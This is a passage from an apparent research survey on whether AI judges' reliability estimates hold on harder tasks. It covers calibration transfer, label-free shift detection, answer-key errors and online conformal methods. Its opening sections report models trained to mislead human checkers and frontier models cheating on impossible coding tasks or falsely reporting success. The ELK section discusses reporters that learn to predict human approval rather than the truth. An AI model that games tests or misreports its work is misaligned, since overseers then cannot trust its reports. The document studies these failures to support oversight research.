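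A judge's error rate can also rise because the supervised system is more capable. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming problems, using the original tests as the judge and a much larger set of tests as the truth. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Iyengar also tested reward models as judges. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. Resetting the threshold for each answering model so that 90% of its right answers passed reduced that number to 9, but this requires labelled answers from the new model.

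The evidence about human supervisors is in dispute. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against reward functions meant to imitate human judgement, then gave people three minutes to check each answer about a long text. After training, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the models' accuracy barely improved. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a post of the same title, they add that they don't question the general point that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Given the problems they reported, the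 65.1% figure is not a reliable guide to the size of that incentive.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the same incentive will affect AI systems' research, because training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. They cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody may know whether a hard research problem is impossible.

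### Supervisors that read other answers

Supervision can also change the supervisor's own scores. The methods that infer accuracy from agreement require judges to work separately, but in many systems a judge reads what other models have said. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that a model's set of possible answers would include the correct one 90% of the time. They then showed the models fabricated answers attributed to other models. Coverage fell to 74% when these peers all gave the same wrong answer, and rose slightly above 90% when they were all right.

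Reweighting the questions can't correct this conditional shift. The questions are the same in both conditions, so every density ratio is 1 and the weighted method returns the same sets as the ordinary one. A developer could include the peers' answers in the description of each case, but then the overlap condition fails, because no calibration case contained any. Hu and Su restored 90% coverage by calibrating under the same peer influence, but the sets grew from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, which made them much less informative. To use this remedy, a developer has to know in advance what the supervisor will read.

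### Predicting the truth or predicting human judgement

A reliability estimate can go wrong in a related way if its labels come from people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes the problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. The system's developers train a "reporter" to read its internal state and report whether the diamond is still there. The training labels come from people who look at the footage.

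Two different reporters would fit these labels. One translates what the system has inferred about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. They give the same answer wherever people judge well, so they can match throughout training and still disagree when the footage is misleading.

A reliability estimate is ambiguous in the same way, since it may have learned to predict whether a verdict is correct or whether people would agree with it. On easy tasks the two predictions coincide. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe this case, in which two features work equally well in the labelled domain and conflict in the target domain. If the developer has also trained the system for human approval, its outputs will tend to be cases where the two predictors disagree. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training cases, a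 perfect predictor of human judgement fits 100 more labels than a perfect predictor of the truth.

An optimist can reply that reporting the truth may be easier to learn than simulating a person, because a capable system already has to represent what is true to do its work. Christiano, Cotra and Xu built a counterexample in which a system, as it becomes more capable, represents the world in terms so unlike human ones that translation gets harder, while people remain as easy to model as before. They also found a possible failure for each of several added training signals, such as a penalty on reporters that need a lot of computation. But they were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples don't show that training is likely to produce the wrong reporter.

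Some experiments support the optimistic reply. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. It trained probes on prompts without the name and tested them on prompts with it. The best probes recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were also harder than those in training. So the models still represented the right answer when they gave a wrong one, and a simple probe could find it. However, the fine-tuning added these errors to models that could already answer correctly, and AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks true statements above false ones.

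In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 became more accurate than its supervisor, so it had not simply learned to predict the weak model's labels. When the training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Burns and colleagues warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate than GPT-2's, because language models learn from vast amounts of text written by people.

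The signal can also pick out the wrong feature. Without using labels, Burns and other colleagues (2022) searched for a direction in models' activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Their method was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved that many features unrelated to truth satisfy the same condition. In their experiments, the method sometimes found the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt, which is close to the failure that Christiano, Cotra and Xu feared.

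Developers can make training more likely to produce the predictor of the truth by including corrected labels for cases that people first judged wrongly and later settled, for example by running an experiment or finding a proof. The two predictors disagree on these cases. If the 100 wrong labels in the earlier example were corrected, the predictor of the truth would fit 100 more labels than the predictor of human judgement.

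## Can a failed transfer be detected before it does harm?

A developer who can't prove that a reliability estimate will hold on harder tasks might settle for detecting when it fails. The developer could look for signs of failure in the unlabelled target cases, or pay for a few target labels and compare the source and target domains.

### What unlabelled cases can reveal

The argument with two imaginary targets also shows that no test without labels can detect a change in correctness alone, where the inputs and the supervisor's outputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports tests on automated risk decisions in which such a change affected none of the monitored quantities. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), which studies models that rank shares, extends the argument to predicted errors and shows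 that no way of combining them can detect such a change better than chance. A developer therefore can't check a reliability estimate by averaging its outputs.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested what a label-free alarm can and can't detect. The alarm monitors models that classify rows of a table after reading labelled examples.

1. The developer sets aside some labelled cases, the anchors, and takes a batch of familiar unlabelled cases.
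2. The developer briefly retrains the last part of the model to answer the anchors correctly and to contradict its own earlier answers on the batch. On familiar cases these aims conflict, so the model's loss on the anchors stays fairly high.
3. Repeating this with many familiar batches gives a record of normal losses.
4. The developer then uses a batch from the target. If its cases are unlike the anchors, the two aims conflict less and the loss on the anchors is unusually low, which triggers the alarm.

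When Nguyen and colleagues changed how common each class was, the alarm distinguished changed batches from unchanged ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of ten datasets. When they kept the inputs the same and swapped the correct answers, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine datasets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. On the tenth, the alarm detected a slight change in the inputs caused by their sampling.

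Changed inputs are also often harmless. On seven datasets where a natural shift did little damage, the alarm stayed off only half the time on average. When the alarm also required a drop in the model's confidence, it stayed off 83% of the time, and its detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But this requirement would suppress real alarms when the model is overconfident, and overconfidence is the failure that a developer has most reason to fear on harder tasks. An earlier method, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025), provably separates harmful from harmless shifts, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true answers.

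*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned error estimate to detect harmful shifts. The method flags cases that the estimate marks as likely errors and raises an alarm when the flagged share grows too much. Suppose it flags 10% of labelled cases, and a fifth of the flagged verdicts are right, so 2% of all cases are wrongly flagged. If it then flags 30% of target cases, and wrongly flagged cases still make up no more than 2%, at least 28% of the target verdicts must be wrong. The guarantee against false alarms depends on wrongly flagged cases not becoming more common, and there is no guarantee that the method will catch a harmful shift. If harder tasks cause confident mistakes, the flagged share can stay at 10% however many of these mistakes there are. On American census data from different states and years, the method caught 48%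 of the harmful shifts.

Old labels can at least show whether the supervisor has changed. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items. Because the set is fixed, any lasting change in the judge's agreement with the labels must come from the judge. This method detected an unannounced switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. A common alternative, repeating a significance test after every new score, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. But re-scoring old items can't show how the same judge performs on harder ones.

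### The accuracy gap as a warning

With a few target labels, a developer can measure how far accuracy has fallen. Afrin and Shihab tested whether this accuracy gap shows that a calibration map has failed. A calibration map is a formula that turns a judge's raw score into a probability. Temperature scaling, the simplest kind, has one parameter, which pulls scores towards 50% or pushes them away. At a temperature of 2, for example, a score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1). Platt scaling has a second parameter that moves all the scores up or down.

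Afrin and Shihab used thirteen judges: twelve open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges scored two small language models' answers to 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school mathematics, code, summaries and reading comprehension. Afrin and Shihab fitted each map on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another, keeping the second domain's other 16 answers as a labelled sample. They did this for every ordered pair of domains with each judge, and repeated it with the second model's answers for eight of the judges, which gave 1,176 transfers.

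The accuracy gap can be zero even when the scores are badly miscalibrated. Suppose half the scores in the labelled domain are 1/4 and half are 3/4, and both are calibrated, so half of all answers are right. In one target domain, nothing changes. In another, the mix of scores is the same, but answers scored 1/4 are right 3/4 of the time and answers scored 3/4 are right 1/4 of the time. Half the answers are still right in both targets, so both have an accuracy gap of zero, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

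A large gap can also be harmless if the scores fall along with accuracy. Afrin and Shihab therefore subtract the change in the average score, which gives a lower bound on the calibration error.

1. Gaps between score and accuracy can't cancel out in the calibration error, even when they run in opposite directions, so it is at least the distance between the target's overall accuracy and its average score.
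2. That distance is at least the accuracy gap between the domains, minus the change in the average score, minus any mismatch between accuracy and average score in the labelled domain.

Suppose accuracy and the average score are both 80% in the labelled domain, but in the target domain accuracy is 50% and the average score is 70%. Accuracy fell by 30 points and the average score by only 10, so the calibration error in the target domain is at least 20 points.

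To turn this into a test, Afrin and Shihab subtract an allowance for sampling error and reject the map if the remaining bound exceeds a tolerance. A map that passes may still be badly calibrated. On simulated data with a tolerance of 10 points, the test never rejected a good map. But it detected none of the failures with 256 labels from each domain, 2.3% with 512 and 12.8% with 1,024. On the real data, where samples had at most 16 labels, it rejected no maps.

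The allowance explains most of this weakness. Under the paper's formula, it is about 33 points with 1,024 labels from each domain, so the observed discrepancy must exceed 43 points. With 16 labels it is more than 100 points, so no result could lead to a rejection. The first step of the derivation gives a better test because it needs only the target's accuracy and average score, which would reduce the allowance to about 11 points with 1,024 labels. A developer with target labels therefore gains nothing by using the accuracy gap in such a test, since including the labelled domain only weakens the bound and adds noise.

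The gap was also unreliable as an informal warning. Its correlation with how much Platt scaling worsened the scores was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 on the second model's answers. The first correlation would have appeared to be 0.44 if Afrin and Shihab had used the same labels to measure the gap and the outcome. The raw scores' error on the 16 target labels was a better predictor and worked for both models' answers.

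### Using target labels to recalibrate

The same 16 labels were more useful for fitting a new map. The table shows results for the eight main judges. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the map gave a worse Brier score than the judge's raw scores. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Map | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate | Harm rate, second model's answers |
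|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |

Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its second parameter adjusts to the share of right answers in the labelled domain. In a fifth of the fits, it gave every answer nearly the same probability, whatever the judge's score. Temperature scaling can do this only at 50%. The differences between the temperature methods are less certain, because the 95% interval is 0% to 24% for the 9% harm rate and 3% to 37% for the 17% rate.

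The new probabilities can be poor even when the harm rate is low. The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, so the best method lowered it to about 0.243. Answering 50% every time would give 0.25. Much of the benefit may come from moving overconfident scores closer to 50%. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't help a developer who sets a threshold from labelled cases.

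Transferred calibration maps did more harm to stronger judges. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters in the second group, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. It worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's raw Brier score of 0.232 by an average of 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the target domain improved the score by the same amount and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers.

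That is only one frontier judge, and with 40 questions per domain the individual results are noisy. The domains differ in type of task and aren't ordered by difficulty. The judges also saw a reference answer for every question, which would not exist for a task that nobody can solve. The audit is good evidence that maps often fail to transfer between ordinary tasks, but it doesn't measure how quickly they fail as tasks get harder.

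### Why the weights gave no warning

Afrin and Shihab also tried reweighting, which can recover the target error exactly when there is covariate shift and the domains overlap. They described each question by its words and word pairs and trained a classifier to tell the domains apart. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0, so the domains had no usable overlap under this description. Platt scaling with weights from the classifier gave a Brier score of 0.362, the same as without the weights.

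A developer could have seen the problem in the classifier's AUROC, but not in the weights. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, which normally means that reweighting has lost almost no precision. But a classifier that separates two domains this well can give every labelled question about the same tiny chance of coming from the target, and rescaling the weights to average 1 then makes them all close to 1. Afrin and Shihab had also capped the largest weights, which removes another possible sign of trouble.

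To check that their method could work at all, they built artificial shifts from the judges' real scores. In the first shift below, answers with below-median scores were right 75% of the time and those with above-median scores 25% of the time, a pattern that their form of Platt scaling can't represent. The labelled sample contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones, so an unweighted map was fitted mostly to scores that were rare in the target. The table gives the Brier score in the target.

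| Shift | No correction | Estimated correction | Correction with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift that the map can't absorb | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The correction in the label-shift row adjusts for the share of right answers, estimated from unlabelled scores, and the other rows use weights. Each correction helped when its assumption held and there was something to correct, but none helped under conditional shift. Weighting therefore failed on the real tasks because that description of the questions lacked overlap, not because the code was faulty. A different description might provide overlap, but the developer would have to defend the covariate shift assumption for it. On the real changes of domain, the label-shift correction made the scores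 worse in 49% of transfers.

### Reusing one calibration for another model

Calibration can also fail to transfer when the questions stay the same and only the supervised model changes. Under label shift, a developer can infer a model's accuracy from a judge's overall approval rate, as in the fact-checking example. If the judge approves 90% of right answers, 5% of wrong ones and 47.5% of all answers, the accuracy is (47.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 50%. The difference between the approval rates for right and wrong answers, here 0.85, is called Youden's J. If those two rates are the same for every model, a developer can measure them once and reuse them.

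In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged the answers, and Fiedler measured their approval rates on Qwen's answers only. The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Uncorrected | Corrected with Qwen's approval rates |
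|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |

In every case, the reused correction made the estimate worse, and its 95% interval lay entirely below zero. In biology, Mistral Large approved 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so Gemma appeared less accurate than it was. The correction then divided the difference in approval rates by Qwen's J of 0.38, which made it 2.6 times larger, in the wrong direction. This division magnifies any mismatch more when the judge is weaker.

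Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models. In biology the difference was large and clearly not due to chance, at 0.29 with Mistral Large as judge and 0.35 with Gemma 4. In mathematics it was smaller, and the intervals included zero for both judges, yet the reused calibration still gave the wrong answer. The check also requires labelled answers from both models, and a developer who has those doesn't need to reuse a calibration. A method that used labels from each model gave estimates of −0.9 and −0.8 points in mathematics. In biology it got the direction right, but its estimates of +14.9 and +13.7 were far above the true 4.8.

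### Alarms that come after the harm

A developer can also keep labelling a few cases while the supervisor is in use. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine one labelled case with 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model guesses the missing labels, and the true labels correct for its errors. The method limits false alarms without assuming anything about the shift or the second model.

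In one test, researchers gave a small language model questions and, from step 200, switched to harder ones that a related, larger model had got wrong. The average error since the start passed the allowed level at step 280, but the alarm came at around step 500. At 16 questions per step, the model answered about 3,500 questions in between. With the labelled cases alone, the alarm came at around step 530. In a similar test on images, the method raised an alarm about 160 steps late, and a method without any labels raised none during the test.

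Some delay is unavoidable because evidence of errors has to accumulate, but the developer can hold back the verdicts in the meantime. Suppose the limit on selective risk is 10%, and the developer checks 20 randomly chosen accepted verdicts from the target before using any, stopping if 5 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is exactly 10%, this check stops an acceptable supervisor only 4% of the time. It catches a failure more than 99% of the time if the true rate is 50%, but only 37% of the time if the rate is 20%, so a check this small can catch a severe failure but will usually miss an error rate of twice the limit.

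## Are there true answers to check against in the harder domain?

Checking 20 verdicts from the target domain works only if somebody can tell which are right. A few dozen trustworthy labels would settle most of the dispute between the four views. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, 16 labels per domain improved the judges' calibration, but those labels came from tasks with reference answers. Labels for harder tasks usually have to come from experts, who may be wrong themselves.

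### Agreement with the labels and agreement with the truth

The guarantees described so far limit a supervisor's disagreement with the labels, such as the majority view of three raters in DeepMind's fact-checking study. If some labels are wrong, the supervisor's actual errors could exceed that limit.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula relating measured accuracy to true accuracy. Let θ be the true accuracy, let s be the chance that a labeller marks something right when it is right, and let a be the chance that the labeller marks it right when it is wrong. The measured accuracy is then sθ + a(1 − θ). Suppose a supervisor gives yes-or-no verdicts and is wrong 10% of the time, and the labeller is independently wrong 8% of the time. The measured accuracy is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 83.6%, so the measured error is 16.4%.

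Even a perfect supervisor would have a measured error of 8%, so no number of these labels could certify a 5% limit. A developer who knows s and a can correct for this by solving the formula for θ, which gives (0.836 − 0.08)/(0.92 − 0.08) = 90%.

The correction fails if the supervisor and the labeller make the same mistakes. The measured error is the sum of their error rates minus twice the share of cases both get wrong. In each row below, the supervisor is wrong on 100 of 1,000 cases and the labeller on 80.

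| Cases both get wrong | Measured error | Error after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (independent) | 16.4% | 10% |
| 40 | 10% | 2.4% |
| 70 | 4% | −4.8% |

The impossible negative figure in the last row would at least alert the developer to a problem, but the correction in the middle row gives a believable 2.4%, which is less than a quarter of the true error.

An AI labeller is more likely to share an AI judge's mistakes. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, used the binomial bound to set thresholds for AI judges that can search the web when unsure. In all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, the average error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit. But in the main experiments, the true labels came from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. Three of the four judges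 were also Qwen models. The measured error rates are probably close to the true ones for these questions, because comparing a short answer with a reference is easy, but a labeller would have no reference for a task that nobody has solved.

### Mistakes in experts' answer keys

Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations to the test *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong. The researchers then consulted the contributors and found subtle errors in the contributors' solutions. In each of these cases, the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50, an error rate of 2%. Each uncorrected mistake in the answer key would have raised that rate by 2 percentage points.

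*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used test made up of very hard questions collected from experts in many subjects. FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, audited the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%. At either rate, a supervisor that was never wrong would fail a 10% error limit if it were graded against the exam's answers.

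In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions with teams of experts and several language models. They confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions changed only the worked solution. On the questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Fitting a reliability estimate to the original key would therefore have trained it to rate many correct answers as unreliable. However, language models helped find the suspect questions and could propose corrections, so the new key may agree with such models partly because they influenced it.

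Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions. The automatic grader rejected every attempt on 98 questions. Physicists reviewed these and attributed 86 of the failures to a flawed question or answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model.

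An audit limited to rejected answers can find only the labelling mistakes that count against the model. In the last row of the table above, the supervisor and the labeller disagree on 40 cases. A perfect review of those cases would correct the labeller's 10 mistakes and leave 30 supervisor errors. The measured error would fall to 3%, while the true error stayed at 10%. To find the 70 mistakes they share, someone would have to review the 960 cases where they agree, about 7% of which are wrong.

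Some audits do look at agreed cases. Ansari and colleagues reviewed all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and found flaws in 30. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind review of 90 labels from 1,400 cybersecurity tasks on which rounds of AI labelling had agreed. The reviewers found two wrong labels. If the 90 had been a plain random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong labels would be 6.8%, without allowing for the reviewers' own mistakes.

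### Sources of new labels

**Machine-checked proofs** come closest to providing labels that are certain to be correct. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules, so the main remaining question is whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. This method can work for very hard problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and for software with a precise specification. Chandra and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes problem and the "dying percolation conjecture", which AI agents solved in 2026 and for which formal proofs are available.

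A finished formal proof shows that a claim is true, but a failed attempt to formalise an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Suppose half of 1,000 written proofs are right, and agents formalise 60% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones. The developer then has 300 labelled proofs, all right. A supervisor that approved everything would make no errors on those 300 but would be wrong on half of the full set. To measure how often the supervisor approves wrong proofs, the developer also needs proofs known to be wrong, either from counterexamples or from errors that experts have located.

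**Executable tests** provide labels for programs, algorithms and anything else a computer can run or simulate. They can reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones, but they miss failures on inputs nobody thought to test. The tests may also be wrong. In *X-Coder* (2026), people checked 150 randomly chosen AI-generated programming tasks and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions and 12.7% of the test labels were wrong. Nearly all the wrong labels came from tests with an empty expected output, which a simple filter could remove. Tasks with good tests have precise requirements, so a supervisor that does well on them may do much worse at judging whether a design is secure or meets its users' needs.

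**Later outcomes** can show whether forecasts, predicted experimental results, and engineering decisions were right, even when no expert could have known at the time. But some failures are slow to appear, and until they do, a flawed design looks sound. Suppose a supervisor approves 1,000 designs, 100 of them flawed, and 30 of the flaws appear within a year. If every design that hasn't failed by then is counted as sound, the error rate among approved designs looks like 3% instead of 10%. There are also no outcomes for the designs the supervisor rejects, because nobody builds them.

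**Expert review of a random sample** can cover any task that experts can judge given enough time. The binomial bound applies without any assumption about transfer because the developer draws the cases from the target domain. But the review takes a lot of expert time. The mathematicians who marked the solutions in Hard2Verify needed about 2.5 hours for each. At that rate, the 29 error-free labels needed for a 10% limit would take at least 73 hours.

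Experts also disagree with each other. In the audit by Ansari and colleagues, two physicists reviewed each of 196 rejected answers and gave different labels to 56. In 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of all 196, they disagreed about whether the model had erred. If both reviewers erred independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 6% of the time. But the reviewers saw an AI-written draft review, which could have led both to the same mistake.

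The sample has to include the cases that experts can't settle. If 28% of verdicts remain unsettled, as with the questions in *HLE-Verified*, and 5% of the others are wrong, the overall error rate could be from about 4% to 32%. The unsettled questions were also not a random selection. Among questions that failed the first check, Zhai and colleagues could usually decide whether a mathematics or biology answer was right, but they left about two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities undecided.

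Reviewers must also check the labels. For *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers examined 400 randomly chosen pairs of cases and found that 389 contained the intended change. They assumed the original labels were correct, so their review would not have caught mistakes in them.

In physics, checkable tasks may differ considerably from the rest. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a good question, and that some fields produce far more such calculations than others. Ansari and colleagues found that leading models now solve most well-posed physics questions, but when they used AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, they had not fully solved any. Open problems are also harder, so this contrast doesn't isolate the effect of checkability, but it does show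 that models can perform almost perfectly on checkable tasks and still fail on the tasks researchers care about most.

### Methods that adjust as feedback arrives

If true answers keep arriving while the supervisor is in use, a developer can adjust the threshold instead of relying on an old calibration set. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed the best-known method for this, adaptive conformal inference, in 2021. For a target miss rate α of 10%, it works as follows.

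1. The method keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which starts at 10%.
2. For each case, it builds a prediction set that would miss the true answer with probability αₜ if recent cases were a good guide.
3. When the true answer arrives, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not. The method then sets αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a small step size such as 0.01.

Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

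The guarantee holds without any assumption about the data. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so αₜ rises. If αₜ goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. Because αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, its decreases after misses and increases after successes must nearly cancel out. Over T cases, the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.01, the limit is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 points after 10,000.

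This guarantee covers the long-run average, not any particular case. A method that returned every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would also have a 10% miss rate but be useless. The update also requires the true answer to every case.

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers a system actually gives. For each question, the method draws a threshold at random, favouring thresholds with low past losses. If the answer's score passes the threshold, the user sees the answer and rates it. Otherwise the system abstains by replying "I don't know". With a 10% error limit and the paper's recommended setting for 10,000 questions, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 0.99 for a wrong one and 0.11 for an abstention. Answering therefore has a lower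 expected loss than abstaining only if the chance of error is below about 11%.

The method learns about many thresholds at once. A thumbs-down on an answer with a score of 0.8 counts against every threshold up to 0.8, because each would have shown that answer. But an abstention doesn't show whether the withheld answer was right, so the method has to show users some doubtful answers to find out whether they have become reliable.

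Lee and colleagues prove that the number of errors beyond the permitted 10% grows no faster than about the square root of the number of questions, even if an adversary chooses the questions. The bound depends on the method's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold. Suppose the regret over 10,000 questions is 200 and the system answers half of them. The bound allows 252 errors on top of the permitted 500, an error rate of 15%. If the system answers only 500 questions, as it might on hard tasks, the bound allows an error rate of 51%. The guarantee also relies on users to identify errors, so a convincing wrong answer that gets a thumbs-up counts as a success.

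### Recertifying after each change

Labels may instead arrive in batches. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that choose from a fixed list of options. Its system sets a threshold with the binomial bound, switches to a stricter threshold when inputs look unfamiliar or an alarm goes off, and fits a new one when labelled cases from the new domain arrive. The researchers say no guarantee is possible for shifts the system has not seen, so they report how often it exceeded a 10% error limit. The table covers nine changed test sets with three training runs each, or 27 tests per model.

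| Threshold rule | Qwen3-0.6B: limit broken | Qwen3-0.6B: cases answered | Qwen3-4B: limit broken | Qwen3-4B: cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Stricter threshold for every case | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

The learned score helped the smaller model a lot, but recognising unfamiliar inputs added little. Using the stricter threshold everywhere was the safest rule, although Saeed and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results and want further tests to confirm it. With a 5% limit, the full system answered almost nothing. The runs share test items, so the 27 tests are not independent.

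New labels did not reliably solve the problem. After further training on the new domains, the system fitted a threshold for each domain on 160 labelled cases. The two models then answered 45% and 67% of requests to a virtual assistant, with error rates of about 4%. They answered no banking questions. On financial news, the first model answered about 5 of 400 cases and got 40% of those wrong, while the second answered about 22 of 300 and got 27% wrong. The smaller model also exceeded the error limit on its original tasks, with an error rate of 11.6%. Saeed and colleagues conclude that certification on 160 cases is fragile.

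### Severe errors and missing feedback

An average guarantee suits a supervisor whose errors do little harm and are quickly discovered. If one wrong approval in 10,000 could cause a disaster, keeping the average error rate at 10%, or even at 0.1%, offers little protection. Adaptive conformal inference would lower its working miss rate by 0.9 points after the disaster, the same as after a trivial mistake. A developer could set a separate limit for severe errors, but showing with 95% confidence that they occur in fewer than one case in 10,000 would require about 30,000 labelled cases with no severe error among them.

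Without feedback, these methods leave the threshold where it was after the last labelled case. If only some cases get feedback, the guarantee covers only those cases, and the verdicts without feedback are probably on the hardest tasks.
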